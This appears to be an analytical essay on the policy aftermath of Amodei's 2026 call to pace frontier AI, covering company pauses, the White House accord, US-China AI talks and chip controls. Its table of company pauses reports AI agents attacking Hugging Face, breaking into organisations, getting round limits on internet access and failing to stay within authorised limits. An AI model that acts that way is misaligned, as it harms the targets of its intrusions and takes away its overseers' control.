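Anthropic had confidentially filed a draft prospectus, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. It had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, roughly the size of the American economy. This claim about the size of the prize became public less than three weeks before Amodei's warning. Anthropic had sent similarly mixed messages to the public and to investors in 2023.

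Karpf shares Amodei's worry that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he argues that the company in front should not decide how fast everyone may go. If all the companies slow down equally, the leader stays in front and its rivals lose their chance to catch up. The leader could gain from this even if its chief executive sincerely believed the warning.

Amodei wrote that people had often accused Anthropic of hype and of trying to capture its regulators. He answered at greater length in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), claiming that Anthropic had given up revenue or large parts of its lead "at many points" for its mission. This is his own account, and a better defence is that promising to improve the product more slowly is unlikely to attract shareholders, especially when AI shares then fall.

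Anthropic's unilateral promise is more revealing than the timing. It agreed to let in evaluators whatever its rivals did, which exposes the company to embarrassment but doesn't oblige it to slow down. The limits on progress depended on other companies and on governments. This is consistent with a sincere belief that slowing down alone would achieve nothing, but also with a wish to look responsible without giving up much. Anthropic appears to have gone public by late November, judging by a headline about its "stock market debut" that ran beside The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*.

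### What the companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their work in August and September. The details below come from the companies' announcements and from reports by Axios, Press Trust of India and Reuters.

| Date | What the company did | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked Hugging Face |
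| 31 August | Anthropic said it had stopped external cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations |
| By 25 September | OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | An agent in training had got round limits on its internet access |
| 28 September | *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI was shelving the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests |

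The incidents explain the timing of all four decisions better than Amodei's essay does. The August pauses came before the essay, and both September decisions followed new evidence that OpenAI's own models were misbehaving. Altman's public agreement with Amodei may still have made it easier for OpenAI to stop, since carrying on would have looked hypocritical, and a company may be less afraid of losing ground once its rivals have also called for caution.

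The evaluators are better evidence that the essay changed something. Altman made his promise in direct reply to it, and by November Anthropic had begun working with evaluators. Amodei has long argued that one company's good practice pushes others to copy it, which he calls a "race to the top", and here a rival promised within a day to match Anthropic. But this is a change in oversight, and companies can keep racing with evaluators on site. Amodei wrote in November that everything was "happening faster", which doesn't suggest the industry had slowed much.

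### Trump and Beijing reject the call

Alberto reports that Trump replied "whoever wins AI wins", and according to ChinaTalk he called the whole affair a conspiracy. In September he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence, wins". The Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026) notes that "superintelligence" is his preferred term for AI in general, so he may not have meant it in the usual sense. He had insisted since returning to office that America must win, so the essay didn't give him the idea, and it didn't change his mind, at least at first.

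Some commentators took his side. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, wrote that Trump was right.

Beijing dismissed Amodei's message as fearmongering. The *Global Times*, a state-run newspaper, called the plan an attempt "to curb China's AI development through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted by Alberto). The accusation had some basis, because Amodei had asked for tighter technological barriers and had made an American lead a condition of slowing down. In the same text, he warned about AI and argued for staying ahead of China, and the *Global Times* responded to the argument about China.

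Yet on 14 September China published a safety framework that named recursive self-improvement as a risk. Officials could hardly have written it in the two days after Amodei's essay, and China had published similar frameworks in September 2024 and September 2025. The framework is therefore evidence that Chinese officials were already worried about the danger, not that Amodei persuaded them. It also undermines the claim that only Americans were taking the problem seriously. According to the Los Angeles Times, Chinese officials say they want specialised AI in industry and everyday life, and that America's pursuit of general AI is the real threat to the world.

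### The accord and the talks with China

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, but it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force".

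Amodei welcomed the accord because it recommended steps similar to his evaluators, but soon asked for more. In his November essay he proposed a law requiring companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and control the pace of frontier development more generally. He still thought stopping AI development was neither possible nor desirable. He said Anthropic could influence other companies more if it led them, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Critics of the safer-hands argument had made the latter point since OpenAI's founding.

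US talks with China moved faster than domestic legislation. On 20 September, Bessent proposed that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. He kept chip controls out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the alert system at the White House later that week. They also set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

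The two governments had been considering official talks on AI since the spring, and the July attack had given them an obvious example of an incident worth reporting, so Amodei may not deserve the credit, even though all this happened within two weeks of his essay. Trump agreed to exchange warnings but not to slow down. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he said in September he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

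In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, as scheduled. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, both sides promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

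The most specific result concerned war. Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This extends Joe Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new agreement would not stop either country from building more powerful AI, and Bessent said it had nothing to do with the two countries' competition.

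Trump's position had changed by then. On 20 November he announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, but adds that nobody had explained what the guardrails would be or when they would apply.

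The executives' warnings are only one possible reason for the change. WGCU reports that a growing number of technology outages had put Trump under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director. In the midterm elections, voters of both parties had shown they opposed unlimited data centre construction. An October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, cited in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. Trump had resisted the warnings in September, when they were loudest, so the outages and the election probably mattered more. He continued to demand more data centres in the United States and said he would not let American companies build them abroad.

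### Danger as a reason to stay ahead

On 16 November, hours before Trump left for Asia, his administration tightened the chip controls. The new rule requires foreign data centres that serve customers in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba to identify their users before they can get advanced American chips. It also requires more licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a higher risk that chips would reach unauthorised users.

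A scandal at Nvidia is a likelier cause of the new rule than Amodei's request for tighter controls two months earlier. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over his relationship with a woman whom American intelligence suspects of spying for China. She led Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for diverting Nvidia chips. China denied the spying allegations. In the Associated Press's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), Bessent says that his deputy had pushed for months to restrict sales to Megaspeed. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council then wrote the rule. They had wanted tougher controls before the scandal, which helped them defeat the Commerce Department.

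Part of the argument over the rule framed AI as a race. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, wrote that Washington couldn't claim to want to win the AI race while protecting loopholes for China. By 2 December, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* had placed recursive self-improvement at the center of the dispute over American technology controls. If AI can speed up its own development, a small advantage in chips could grow into a large one. The idea that Amodei used to argue for a slower pace can therefore also support a harder line on China.

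Bessent used the danger of AI to argue for speed. In The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi did not discuss Nvidia's Huang* (2026), he called American laboratories "our shield" against foreign AI and said that the best defence against AI cyberattacks was to let those laboratories continue at the frontier. "There's no turning back on this," he said. Critics of the warnings had predicted that officials would respond by arguing that AI was safer in their own country's hands. But Bessent had already been pushing for an American lead, so the danger may have given him a better argument without changing what he wanted.

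In PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026), Bessent says that the proper restrictions on chip exports are now in place. Nvidia could still sell its H200 chip to China under licence, though Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few. Trump made the usual argument against tighter restrictions, that China will make its own chips if America refuses to sell them.

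### How much of its lead would America lose?

Amodei's condition meant that the central question for anyone who wanted to slow down was how far ahead America was and how long its lead would last. Several researchers tried to answer it that autumn, and most thought America could safely go more slowly than politicians supposed.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argued that the gap of a few months between American and Chinese models matters less than computing power, of which the United States has about nine times as much as China. 80,000 Hours estimates roughly 16 times as much. More computing power lets a country run more experiments and more AI workers at once, and Parrack expects this advantage to grow as AI takes over more of the research.

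A country may also be able to give up much of that computing power without losing much of its lead, because each improvement in AI takes several times as much computing as the one before. If each step takes three times as much, for example, a country with nine times its rival's computing power is two steps ahead. If it gives up half of its computing power, it still has 4.5 times as much as its rival and is about 1.4 steps ahead, so it loses only about a third of its lead. The factor of three is invented, but the same pattern holds for other factors.

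ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published on 3 December, adds that Chinese laboratories depend on following American ones. They train on the output of American models, copy methods that have already worked, and get access to American chips. The article estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without these advantages. If American companies tested each new model for an extra six months before release, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, and the gap might barely change. But delaying releases is not the slowdown Amodei asked for, because the companies would keep building better models in the meantime. Limits on computing or automated research would slow that work, and the article expects America would then lose part of its lead but probably not all of it.

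If these estimates are right, the United States could regulate its own companies without waiting for an agreement with China. But they may be wrong, because China could pool its computing power while American companies kept theirs divided, or the export controls could fail. Parrack considers both possibilities. Chinese laboratories might also learn to innovate more once they had less to copy.

A joint slowdown would need China's agreement, and Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will never accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. Amodei's condition would require nearly that. Salib proposes that the United States threaten to throttle trade until China agrees to a mutual deal. Beijing had already threatened countermeasures over the November chip rule, a much smaller provocation.
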